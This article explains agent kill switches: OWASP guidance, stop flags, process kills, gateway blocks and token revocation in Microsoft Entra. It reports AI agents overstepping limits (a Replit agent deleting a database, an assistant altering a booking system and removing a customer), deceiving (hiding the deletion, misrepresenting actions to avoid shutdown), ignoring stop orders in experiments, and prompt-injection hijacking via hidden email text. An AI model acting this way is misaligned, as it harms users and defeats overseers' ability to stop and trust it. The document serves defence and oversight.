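# Agent kill switches: halting a misbehaving AI agent and revoking its access

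## What OWASP and other security guidance ask for

An agent kill switch is an emergency control that immediately stops a misbehaving AI agent by halting it, revoking the keys and tokens it uses, or both. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommended kill switches in December 2025 as a defence against "rogue agents". Government cyber security agencies and AI companies have since published much of the same advice, often using different terms.

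An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software called the harness does everything else. The harness gives the model its instructions and context, then checks the reply for a request to use a tool, such as one that pays an invoice or sends an email. If it finds a request, it executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task ends or something interrupts it. OpenAI warns in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent. What a runaway agent can reach depends on the machine it runs on, the controls around that machine and the credentials it can use.

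A credential is a key, token, certificate or password that lets the agent use another system. Many agents use access tokens, which are usually short-lived and which a service accepts as proof of permission. The service often checks only the token, so it may accept one long after the program that obtained it has stopped running. Stopping an agent therefore requires both halting it, which means stopping its process or loop so that it takes no further actions, and revoking its credentials, which means making them invalid before they would expire. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A buyer whose vendor offers a "kill switch" should ask which of the two it performs.

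The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses the phrase in another sense. The bill, which two congressmen introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of the model), cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware, in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, reported that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked researchers what such a switch would do. Michael Vermeer of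 the RAND Corporation told him that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, but that a local cutoff is probably trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. An operator's kill switch is local, and Vermeer is probably right about halting, but unplugging a cable does not revoke a token that the agent has already handed to something else.

### Rogue agents and hijacked agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The ten risks are coded ASI01 to ASI10. The list is voluntary, but OpenAI and the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance cite it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, three of the project's leaders, wrote in the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that they designed the entries in response to real incidents.

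Rogue agents are the tenth entry, ASI10. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes them as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. Its example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and ran a command that deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then hid the deletion and lied about it.

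Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, a software developer's account of applying the list to his own health-data assistant, uses a broader definition. It counts an agent as rogue if it departs from its intended function, whether through attack, fault or misalignment (the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). The causes include misconfiguration, faults in the model and bugs in the harness, so an agent can go rogue after a routine software update, without an attacker. This definition is better for anyone building a kill switch, because the switch has to stop the agent whatever the cause.

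Agents can misbehave even in everyday tasks. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got the booking they had asked for, but the agent could not undo the removal, and a kill switch could not have undone it either.

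Hijacking is a separate entry on OWASP's list, ASI01. An attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. Sotiropoulos describes an email with hidden text. When the user asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the hidden text makes it send earlier emails and their attachments to an outsider. The agent has followed one malicious instruction, and the obvious remedy is to delete the email and block the route it came in by.

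The security vendor PointGuard AI, in *OWASP ASI10*, distinguishes most clearly between a hijack and the misbehavior ASI10 covers. A hijack may start the trouble, but ASI10 concerns how the agent behaves afterwards, including misconduct that continues once the malicious source is gone. A rough test would be to remove the planted instruction and see whether the agent returns to its task. This is of little use in the first minutes of an incident, when an operator sees only that something is wrong and may not know about any planted instruction. The distinction matters more for deciding what to repair than for deciding whether to stop the agent, since a hijacked agent that is still sending out email needs stopping just as urgently.

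### What the containment wording leaves open

OWASP sorts its mitigations for ASI10 into seven groups: governance and logging; isolation and boundaries; monitoring and detection; containment and response; identity attestation and enforcement of behavioural integrity; periodic behavioural attestation; and recovery and reintegration. "Attestation" here means proof, usually cryptographic, that an agent is the one it claims to be and still runs the expected prompts and tools.

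The kill switch is one of the containment measures. OWASP, as quoted by Velida, asks for rapid mechanisms "like kill-switches and credential revocation to instantly disable rogue agents". It next asks operators to quarantine a suspect agent in a sandbox so that investigators can examine it.

This goal leaves out much of what a builder needs. OWASP does not specify who may stop an agent, which could be the engineer on call, the department that owns the agent or an automatic rule. Its recovery group is stricter and calls for a human to approve the agent's return to production. Requiring a person for the restart but allowing a machine to trigger the stop seems right to me in most cases, though stopping an agent in the middle of a delicate operation can also do harm.

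OWASP doesn't specify how fast "instantly" is. Operators can measure the exposure window, which is the time between the order to stop and the moment the agent can no longer act, but OWASP sets no limit on it. The recommendations in the periodic-attestation group do include credentials that last for a single run, which would shorten the window even if revocation failed.

The location of the control is also open. It could sit in the harness, in the service that issues credentials, or in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Velida chose the credential service and gave his assistant its own identity in Microsoft's Entra directory. Disabling that identity is meant to cut the assistant off from its data within seconds while the website around it keeps running. He notes that if the assistant had shared the website's identity, disabling it would have taken everything down. His tokens last about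 an hour, so whether access ends within seconds depends on how each service treats tokens already issued. The switch is also manual, so someone has to notice the misbehaviour and type a command.

The containment group does not require testing the kill switch. Velida walks through a hypothetical incident from detection to recovery but reports no drill.

### What other guidance adds

The most official of the other documents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies never use the term "kill switch", but they recommend most of the parts from which an operator could build one. They want live monitoring that allows a task to be interrupted, and rules that automatically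 restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want a registry of approved agents and keys, with access denied to anything outside it. An operator could revoke an agent's access by removing it from the registry, provided that services check the registry on every request.

The agencies recommend that systems fail safe by default, with agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a human. This is weaker than a kill switch. It helps with an agent that is confused but still working as designed. It is a poor defence against a rogue agent if the agent itself has to recognise the uncertainty. The agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown, so a control for rogue agents has to work without the agent's cooperation.

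The agencies also have an entry on rogue agents, but it is narrower than OWASP's. It covers a compromised agent that spreads false information or malicious plans to other agents, and the agencies treat faults without an attacker under a separate heading. They go further on testing than OWASP's containment guidance does, telling organisations to develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) came closer to asking for a kill switch, recommending mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent's operations where necessary.

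OpenAI does not use the term either, but its guide gives the most usable instructions of the group. For each agent in production, OpenAI recommends that the organisation write down who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also recommends drills before an agent receives broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Responders should revoke only as much authority as they need to contain the problem, so that useful work elsewhere can continue, and then check that any work the agent delegated has also stopped. Automatic responses should stay within limits that people approved beforehand. OpenAI gives no target times for these steps.

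The guide is also relevant to where a kill switch can be placed. A company that runs its own harness can halt the process directly. When a provider runs the harness, the company depends on whatever stop function the provider offers, though it still decides which of its own systems the agent may use. OpenAI sells such services and has an interest in how customers divide the responsibility, but these technical constraints are the same with any provider.

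In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes a common scale for agent autonomy. It has six levels, from 0 (the system only informs) to 5 (it sets its own goals). At Level 2, where a person approves a plan and the agent carries it out, he asks for a way to pause or cancel. At Level 4, where an agent acts across a broad area and people only watch for anomalies, he asks for "immediate kill-switch capabilities", continuous monitoring and sign-off by senior executives. He offers the scale for discussion, so it should not be cited as a standard. A kill switch can also be necessary below Level 4, since a Level 3 agent acts alone within set boundaries and can do plenty of damage if they are badly drawn.

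Unlike the guidance above, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The system must be able to halt in a safe state, meaning that stopping leaves no dangerous or half-finished operation behind. OWASP's containment wording has no equivalent requirement. Article 14(4)(e) does not mention credentials, so a button that halted the agent but left its tokens valid might satisfy the text and still fail as a kill switch. Many business agents will also fall outside the high-risk class.

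### A payment agent

A hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers illustrates these gaps. It makes one payment call every five seconds, authorized by an access token that is valid for 60 minutes. It has started a sub-agent, which does part of its task and has its own token. The agent sends payment notices using a mail API key for the company's email service. This key is a fixed credential that other software also uses.

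Suppose the agent starts buying things nobody asked for. OpenAI describes a similar case: an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, so the payment service has no basis for blocking the renewal, even though the company never authorised the new contract. If an employee notices but needs ten minutes to find someone with the authority to stop the agent, the agent makes another 120 payment calls before the exposure window opens.

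The order to stop then has to reach several places. Halting the main agent may leave the sub-agent running. Revoking the main agent's token leaves the sub-agent's token valid, and revoking the mail key would also cut off every other program that uses it.

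## Halting the running agent

An order to stop can act in four places: on the model, in the harness, on the process or container that runs the harness, and at the gateway or network through which the agent reaches other systems. Only a stop on the model needs the model's cooperation, but none of the four reaches everything. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people interrupt machines and software, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. He analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the gap was mostly in technical capacity. For informational and economic harms, it was mostly legal or institutional.

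### Asking the model to stop

The weakest way to halt an agent is to send it a message. An operator can type "stop", or a server can add a notice to its output, but the agent stops only if the model responds by ending the task. A message doesn't break anything, and a cooperative model can finish its current step and report what it has done. However, the process, its sub-agents and any queued jobs keep running unless the model stops them.

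Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often models comply with an instruction to stop. He gave agents the harmless task of checking the disk, memory, load and busiest processes on a real server, then writing a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands and return control to the operator. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

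Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. When the notice was in command output, the models did not acknowledge it in any of 20 runs. When it came as a more prominent message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task.

On the same set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini also completed all ten control runs, which had no notice, so it was stopping in response to the notice. The 95% confidence interval for its 80% stopping rate is 56% to 94%.

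The task was short, and Munirathinam points out that an agent that finishes two read-only commands before reporting the halt may be wrapping up rather than defying the order. But a payment agent that did the same could make two more payments after being told to stop.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and there seems to be no public repeat of the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest related study, *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) interrupted six strong models during long web tasks. The models still had difficulty when users added to, revised or withdrew a request, but these interruptions changed the goal rather than ordering a full stop. Newer models may obey a direct message more reliably, but they may also become less likely to obey a notice in tool output, since ignoring instructions there is a sensible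 defence against prompt injection.

A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, so a message telling the agent to stop would not count as one, even if agents usually obeyed it. Munirathinam notes that some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so the agent must also not be able to alter the control that stops it.

### A stop flag in the harness

Because the harness executes every tool call, it can refuse one whatever the model writes. The simplest way to build this is a stop flag, a value in a separate store that the harness reads before each call:

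```
before each tool call:
    try:
        flag = flag_store.read(task_id, timeout = 0.2 seconds)
    on timeout, error or missing value:
        flag = "STOP"

    if flag is exactly "RUN":
        execute the call
    else:
        log the refused call
        end the loop without returning to the model
```

Only an explicit "RUN" lets the call through, so the agent stops if the harness cannot read the flag. Engineers call this failing closed. However, an outage in the flag store also stops every agent that depends on the store. If that is unacceptable, the builder could let the harness reuse the last value it read for a limited time, but this lengthens the exposure window. A grace period of 30 seconds would allow the payment agent up to six more payments.

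The last line of the pseudocode also matters because if the harness returned an error to the model and carried on, the model would get another turn and might try a different tool.

*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) includes working code for a similar flag. Hemingway recommends failing closed, but his sample treats a missing value as permission to continue. The sample also reads the flag from an environment variable, which a process receives when it starts and an operator cannot normally change from outside while the process is running. To halt a running agent, the sample therefore needs the external store, such as a Redis database, that he suggests for production.

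The agent must have no write access to that store. An agent with a command line on the machine that runs its harness may be able to edit the flag, change the code that checks it or start a second process that never checks it. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, with the harness and the flag outside, blocks the most direct ways of doing this.

A flag stops the agent between calls, so a call that has already started will run to its end. A script that an earlier call left in the background will also run to its end. Stopping between calls can still leave a task unfinished, for example with an invoice paid but not marked as paid in the accounts. Sub-agents stop only if their own harnesses check the flag, which is why the pseudocode looks it up by task and not by agent. Queued jobs need the same check when a worker picks them up. A flag won't stop the agent if the harness has hung or has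 a bug that skips the check.

Munirathinam tested a mechanism similar to the flag, an interceptor that scans each tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. He ran six models from four vendors on a mock task. The interceptor stopped all 120 runs with no further tool actions, and it never triggered in 60 control runs. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 actions after the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 stops. The other five models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

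The design guarantees the perfect score, as Munirathinam says, because the model gets no turn in which to refuse. The test does provide evidence that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, including several calls at once. The mechanism covers only agents inside the wrapped loop, and an agent that never receives the notice in a tool result keeps running. Anyone who can write to a tool's output could also stop the agent by planting the notice there. A flag in a separate store avoids both problems.

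### Limits on steps, spending and repetition

A person or a program still has to set the flag. Hemingway retells a second-hand account of four research agents that ran in production for eleven days while every health check passed. Two of them were sending each other messages in a loop, thousands of times a day, and nobody noticed until someone opened an invoice for $47,000. A simple counter would catch this fault. Hemingway's sample code ends a run after 50 steps, which would stop his demonstration agent in about ten seconds, since it makes five calls a second.

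Spending limits are harder to enforce. If the harness checks the total only between attempts at a task, one long attempt can run far past the limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that enforces the limit during an attempt and reserves part of the budget, so that a hard stop still leaves a written handoff for whoever takes over.

They also proved a limit on the total number of attempts when a later step can send work back to an earlier one. Let *m*ᵥ be the number of attempts allowed for step *v*, and let *R* be the number of such repairs allowed in the whole run. The worst case is then

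(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

With five steps, three attempts each and two repairs, the agent can make at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. The proof requires a single repair budget for the whole run. If each step had its own, two steps could keep sending work back to each other and restoring each other's attempts, and the loop might never end. The same reasoning applies to sub-agents. If the spending cap is $100 per agent, an agent that starts ten more can bring the total to $1,100. Builders should also check that each limit is enforced, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had declared but not enforced.

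Repeated actions need a different trigger. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a "circuit breaker" for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Such an agent might keep restarting a service when the real fault is in a database the service depends on. The circuit breaker blocks the agent and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated policy refusals, or a change that does not improve the alert that prompted it. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

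None of these limits would necessarily catch the payment agent from the previous section. It can buy unauthorised subscriptions at its usual pace without tripping a rate limit. A budget for model usage would not help much, since the agent can move a great deal of money using a few dollars' worth of tokens. The harness could cap the total value of payments per hour, which would limit the loss but not detect the fault.

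### Killing or freezing the process

An operator can also stop the process from outside, through the operating system or the software that manages its container. This works even if the harness has hung. Container platforms usually send the process a request to exit, then force it to end after a delay. Kubernetes waits 30 seconds by default, so the agent could make six more payments if the harness keeps running after the request.

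The more common problem is that the agent starts running again. Kubernetes replaces containers that die, so killing one may only restart the agent. The operator has to set the number of copies to zero, a step Podala Narasimha includes in his kill switch. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that durable-execution platforms such as Temporal let a long task survive the death of its process. If an agent runs on one, the operator must cancel the task itself, or another worker will resume it. Killing a container ends every process inside it, but doesn't stop sub-agents in other containers or jobs the agent has handed to a queue or scheduler.

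A forced kill is also the most disruptive way to stop an agent. It discards everything the process held in memory, including unsaved results, and does not cancel requests that other services have already accepted.

Freezing the process suspends it with its memory intact, which is better for an investigation. However, a frozen process may hold database locks that block other software, and an automatic health check may treat it as failed and restart it. The operator should turn off automatic restarts before freezing the process.

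### Blocking the agent at its gateway or network

The fourth option leaves the agent running but prevents it from reaching anything. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents can act only through a gateway, which checks the tool name and arguments of every call. His kill switch is a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, scales the agent to zero, quarantines it with a network policy and ends its gateway sessions. He argues that cutting off the identity, including at the gateway, would be enough even if the process survived, because the agent has no other way to act.

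I find the argument convincing only as far as the gateway is the only route. Podala Narasimha's design lets the agent connect directly to its model provider, so an agent blocked only at the gateway could still run up model costs and send data to the provider. The quarantine policy can close that route. In Kubernetes, the network software determines whether a new policy also cuts open connections, so an operator should test this before relying on it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design stops an attack.

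A gateway block has two advantages over killing the process. It still applies if the agent restarts, and it can cover sub-agents, provided that they use the same gateway and the block applies to the whole task. The payment agent shares its mail key with other programs. If the gateway holds that key and the agent never sees it, the gateway can refuse the agent's emails while the other programs keep using the key. The block cannot recall a request that the gateway has already forwarded. If it also cuts off the reply to a payment request, the agent's records will not show whether the payment went through.

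The agent must not be able to change these rules either. Podala Narasimha's sample policy stops agents from altering workloads in the part of the cluster where agents run or in Kubernetes' system areas. The cluster's central server enforces the policy, so it applies even if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

In September, NVIDIA (2026) introduced a commercial platform with this kind of separation. It combines OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents, with a hardware monitor called Sentry. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's controls stay in place when an agent runs generated code or starts child processes. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests and holds the real credentials, adding them only to requests that pass.

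Sentry is optional and runs on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit with security functions separate from the host computer. In October, NVIDIA (2026) said Sentry sits on the agent's only path to the model, where it can inspect traffic and contain an agent within milliseconds. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) also attributes the speed claim to the company. Even if accurate, the claim describes how quickly Sentry acts once it has identified a violation, and it might not identify an unauthorised subscription from an approved vendor as a violation. Cutting the path to the model also prevents new decisions but may not stop a script that is already running.

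*What OpenShell gets right, what NemoClaw still can't fix*, published by the security vendor Trend Micro before the September launch, calls OpenShell's isolation "a genuine architectural win". It objects, however, that OpenShell does not prevent a compromised agent from passing bad instructions to agents further down the chain. Those agents need their own stops, because halting the first one does not withdraw the instructions it has already sent.

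An agent that breaks out can end up beyond its operator's controls altogether. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Immediate and controlled stops

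Stopping at once is not always safest. Engineers who build industrial machinery settled on a vocabulary for this problem in the standard IEC 60204-1, which defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives short definitions under the standard's European name. They carry over to a payment in progress as follows:

| Category | On a machine | On a payment in progress |
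|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | The operator kills the process before the bank replies, so the payment may go through with no record of it |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The harness refuses new calls, waits for the bank's reply, records it and exits |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The harness finishes the payment and pauses, with its process and credentials still active |

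According to a product manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, and must override all other functions. Category 2 is for changing operating modes, not for dangerous situations, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. By the same logic, a "pause" button that leaves the agent's process and credentials active is useful while a person reviews a plan, but it is not a kill switch.

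For the payment agent, a controlled stop (category 1) is usually better. After a category 0 stop, a restarted agent may find an invoice still marked as unpaid and pay it again. Builders can reduce this risk by sending a unique reference with each payment, so that the payment service recognises a repeat. A controlled stop needs a deadline, perhaps ten seconds, after which the operator kills the process even if the bank has not replied. If the operation in progress is itself harmful, such as an upload of customer data to an outsider, the operator should use category 0 immediately.

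The harness, not the model, should carry out the controlled stop. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, a halted agent should complete only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state. That is reasonable for a cooperative agent, but it would give a rogue agent another turn. The builder therefore has to define the safe state in advance, and Perez observes that the EU's AI Act does not settle what counts as one. For the payment agent, a workable definition is that the harness has recorded the outcome of every payment it has sent.

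A category 1 stop is complete only when the power is off. For the payment agent, that means revoking its access token as well as ending its process.

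## Revoking the agent's credentials

To cut off the payment agent's access, the operator has to know about every credential the agent holds and revoke each one with its issuer.

### What the operator has to revoke

An agent usually holds more than one credential. Velida's health-data assistant reaches its database through a Microsoft Entra identity, but its settings also include a key for the gateway in front of his data services and another for Anthropic's API. Disabling the Entra identity leaves both keys valid. An inventory should therefore list every credential, its issuer, its expiry time and any other software that uses it.

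| Credential | How to revoke it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Revoke it at the issuer, if the issuer allows this | The token itself, at services that check it locally |
| Refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without a fresh sign-in | Revoke it at the issuer | Access tokens it has already obtained |
| API key | Delete it at the service that issued it | Usually nothing, but other software that shares the key stops too |
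| Cloud role session, a temporary login to a cloud platform | On AWS, add a rule to the role that denies sessions opened before a chosen time | New sessions, unless the agent also loses the right to open them |
| Certificate | Remove it from the agent's identity or revoke it at the issuer | Tokens the agent has already obtained with it |
| Permission delegated by a user | Withdraw the user's consent | Tokens the agent has already obtained under it |
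| Sub-agent's credentials | Revoke each one separately | Any credential missing from the inventory |

Each agent needs its own identity because the company cannot safely delete a shared key, such as the mail key, until every other program that uses it has a replacement. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) adds that a separate identity lets the operator cut off an agent without locking out the person it works for. Auth0 sells identity services, but the point applies whichever product a company uses.

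A separate identity does not cover access that a user has delegated to the agent. In Entra, the user is the subject of the token for delegated access, so a policy that blocks agent identities does not apply to it, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft provides separate policies for agents that have their own user accounts and for people signing in to agents, and an operator needs all three policies to block everything.

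### Why a revoked token may still work

Many services can check an access token without contacting its issuer. With this kind of token, disabling the agent's identity works as follows:

1. Before the incident, the agent proves its identity to the issuer and receives a signed token containing its permissions and expiry time.
2. On each call, the payment service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the permissions and expiry time.
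3. The operator disables the identity, and the issuer stops giving the agent new tokens.
4. The payment service has no information about the change, so it accepts the old token until it expires.

In Entra, this gap can last up to 90 minutes, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security company ERNW.

Many services use the OAuth standard to grant software limited access through tokens. Under RFC 7009, a program can ask the issuer to revoke a token. Issuers that implement RFC 7009 must support this for refresh tokens, but support for access tokens is only recommended. The request must include the token and come from the program that received it, so a separate kill switch needs either a copy of the token or an administrative function provided by the issuer. Even a successful request has no effect on a service that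 never checks the token with the issuer, as Insinuator points out.

Another OAuth standard, RFC 7662, lets the service send a token to the issuer to check whether it is active, which is called introspection. Revocation can then take effect on the next call, but services often reuse the issuer's response for a short time to reduce traffic, and a revoked token keeps working until the stored response expires.

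Alternatively, the issuer can notify the service. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how issuers and services send each other security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) specifies the events, such as session revocation. The service can still check tokens locally, but it also rejects any token that an event has invalidated.

### How many calls the payment agent can still make

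The exposure window for a token ends when the token expires or when the service starts refusing it, whichever comes first:

calls after the order = calls per minute × min(minutes left on the token, minutes until the service refuses it)

Suppose the payment agent has 40 minutes left on its 60-minute token when the order to stop arrives, and its sub-agent has 55 minutes left on a separate token. The agent makes 12 calls a minute and the sub-agent makes four. The operator revokes both tokens but halts neither process.

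| How the payment service handles revocation | Calls by the main agent | Calls by the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| It checks tokens locally and receives no signal | 480 | 220 |
| It receives a signal after 5 minutes | 60 | 20 |
| It asks the issuer and reuses each answer for 30 seconds | up to 6 | up to 2 |
| It receives a signal after 5 seconds | about 1 | at most 1 |

With local checking, the two agents can make a total of 700 calls. If the operator revokes only the main agent's token, the sub-agent can still make its 220 calls, no matter how quickly the signal about the main agent arrives. These figures hold only if neither agent can obtain a new token. If the operator overlooks a refresh token, the calls can continue well past the 40 or 55 minutes.

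### Delays in Microsoft Entra

Entra supports neither RFC 7009 revocation nor introspection. Microsoft objects to introspection because an extra request for every API call would add too much overhead and would not scale. That concern is fair at Microsoft's volume of traffic, but the payment agent would add only 12 requests a minute, so a company that runs its own payment service could probably check every call.

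Microsoft instead uses continuous access evaluation, a signalling feature based on CAEP. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the white paper behind the blog post, measured how quickly it works. After an administrator revoked a user's refresh tokens, SharePoint and Teams usually began rejecting the user's existing access token within 10 to 20 seconds. Exchange and Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's cloud data, usually took about five minutes. ERNW ran each test three times on user accounts, not agents, so these times are only a rough guide.

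In some tests, a service refused one request and then accepted a later one. ERNW thinks this happened because the servers behind a load balancer did not all update at once. A single refusal therefore does not prove that the agent has lost access.

Most of Microsoft's services do not appear to support the feature. ERNW found support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens it could inspect. Microsoft has continued to expand coverage, adding its Power Platform in August, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

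Even when a service supports revocation signals, the program requesting a token chooses whether those signals can revoke it. An agent that requests its own tokens could therefore ask for ones that the signals can't revoke. The harness or a separate credential service should request the tokens for it.

Early revocation is more limited for software identities than for users. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, and only if the application opts in. It does not cover managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages automatically, and the documentation does not mention agent identities. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how, where early revocation is supported, an administrator can mark an application as compromised and have Entra revoke its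 access before its tokens expire.

An older, undated test in michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* had a worse result. A token kept working at Graph for up to 24 hours after it was issued, even though the tester had deleted the application's entry in the directory. The token belonged to a signed-in user, so the result may not apply to tokens that an application obtains for itself.

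### Testing Velida's claim

Velida's kill switch disables his agent's blueprint, the template Entra uses to create agent identities. He writes that this takes effect immediately, with tokens already in use failing at his gateway and the next tool call returning an error. He does not report testing this.

According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling an agent identity prevents it from authenticating and receiving tokens, but the instructions do not mention tokens it already has. Microsoft's published list of checks that services should make on agent tokens includes the issuer, expiry time and permissions, but not asking Entra whether the token is still valid. The documented early revocation for software identities would not cover Velida's agent, because it calls an Azure API gateway and a Cosmos DB database, not Microsoft Graph.

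Some evidence supports his view. Project notes on Microsoft's GitHub site, *Conditional Access (CA)*, describe an emergency policy that blocks new tokens immediately and existing sessions within 30 to 60 seconds. Blocking existing sessions this way requires services to recheck the policy during a session, but Microsoft's list of token checks does not include that step. ERNW also cites an earlier test in which disabling a user account stopped some tokens that did not support revocation signals.

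Velida's claim is therefore right for new tokens but unproven for existing ones. If his gateway and database check tokens locally, the agent could keep its access for up to an hour, the token lifetime he gives. The window may be shorter, since *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (Compass Security, 2026) reports agent tokens that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. He could test this by disabling the blueprint and repeatedly calling both services with a token issued beforehand.

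Of the two commands he gives for the switch, the one to use disables the blueprint's account in the directory. The other would not disable the agent, because it turns off a setting for device sign-in without a user, which is already off by default.

### Shorter token lifetimes

If a service only checks tokens locally, shortening their lifetime is the simplest way to reduce the exposure window. The payment agent could make up to 720 calls after losing its identity with a 60-minute token, but no more than 60 with a five-minute token.

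Shorter token lifetimes increase traffic and make agents more vulnerable to outages. Five-minute tokens need 12 times as many renewals as 60-minute ones. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access before the issuer recovers, compared with about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens that expire at evenly spread times. Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes for its users but found this hurt reliability without removing the risk.

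Microsoft then lengthened the lifetime of tokens that support its revocation signals. They can now last up to 28 hours, which Microsoft says makes applications more stable. ERNW found these longer lifetimes at only seven of the 33 supporting resources, but at those seven a missed signal could leave access open for more than a day. Administrators can return users to the normal lifetime by setting how often they must sign in, but Microsoft says this setting is not available for agent identities.

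A token lasting five or ten minutes seems a reasonable starting point for an agent that moves money, provided the harness can pause safely when renewal fails. An agent that only reads public documents can use a token that lasts longer.

### Revoking access through a chain of agents

Revoking a parent agent's credentials may leave its sub-agents' credentials valid. RFC 7009 recommends that an issuer revoking a refresh token also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, but this does not cover a sub-agent with a separate grant. The system that creates sub-agents should therefore record a task identifier and a parent for every credential, so that the operator can find and revoke them all.

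The operator should block new agents and new tokens before revoking the credentials already in use. Otherwise, the main agent may start another sub-agent before it loses the ability to do so. Finally, the operator should verify that issued access and delegated work are contained, as OpenAI advises.

Entra's blueprints make it harder to revoke an agent's access. Compass Security found that a blueprint holds the secrets and certificates used to sign in, and that every agent identity created from it uses them. A blueprint can also always create new identities, which may inherit its permissions. Disabling one agent identity is enough if the agent can use only that identity. But if the agent or an attacker has the blueprint's secret, they can create a replacement, so the operator must disable the blueprint itself.

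Disabling the blueprint stops all of its agents, including those working properly. If other organisations use the same blueprint, disabling it globally can break their agents as well. A company that wants to stop the payment agent alone should give it a separate blueprint, not just a separate identity.

Deleting a blueprint also deletes its agent identities, and Microsoft allows only 30 days to reverse the deletion. Disabling the blueprint is the better choice during an incident because it keeps the records in place for an investigation.

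### Rechecking authority before an action

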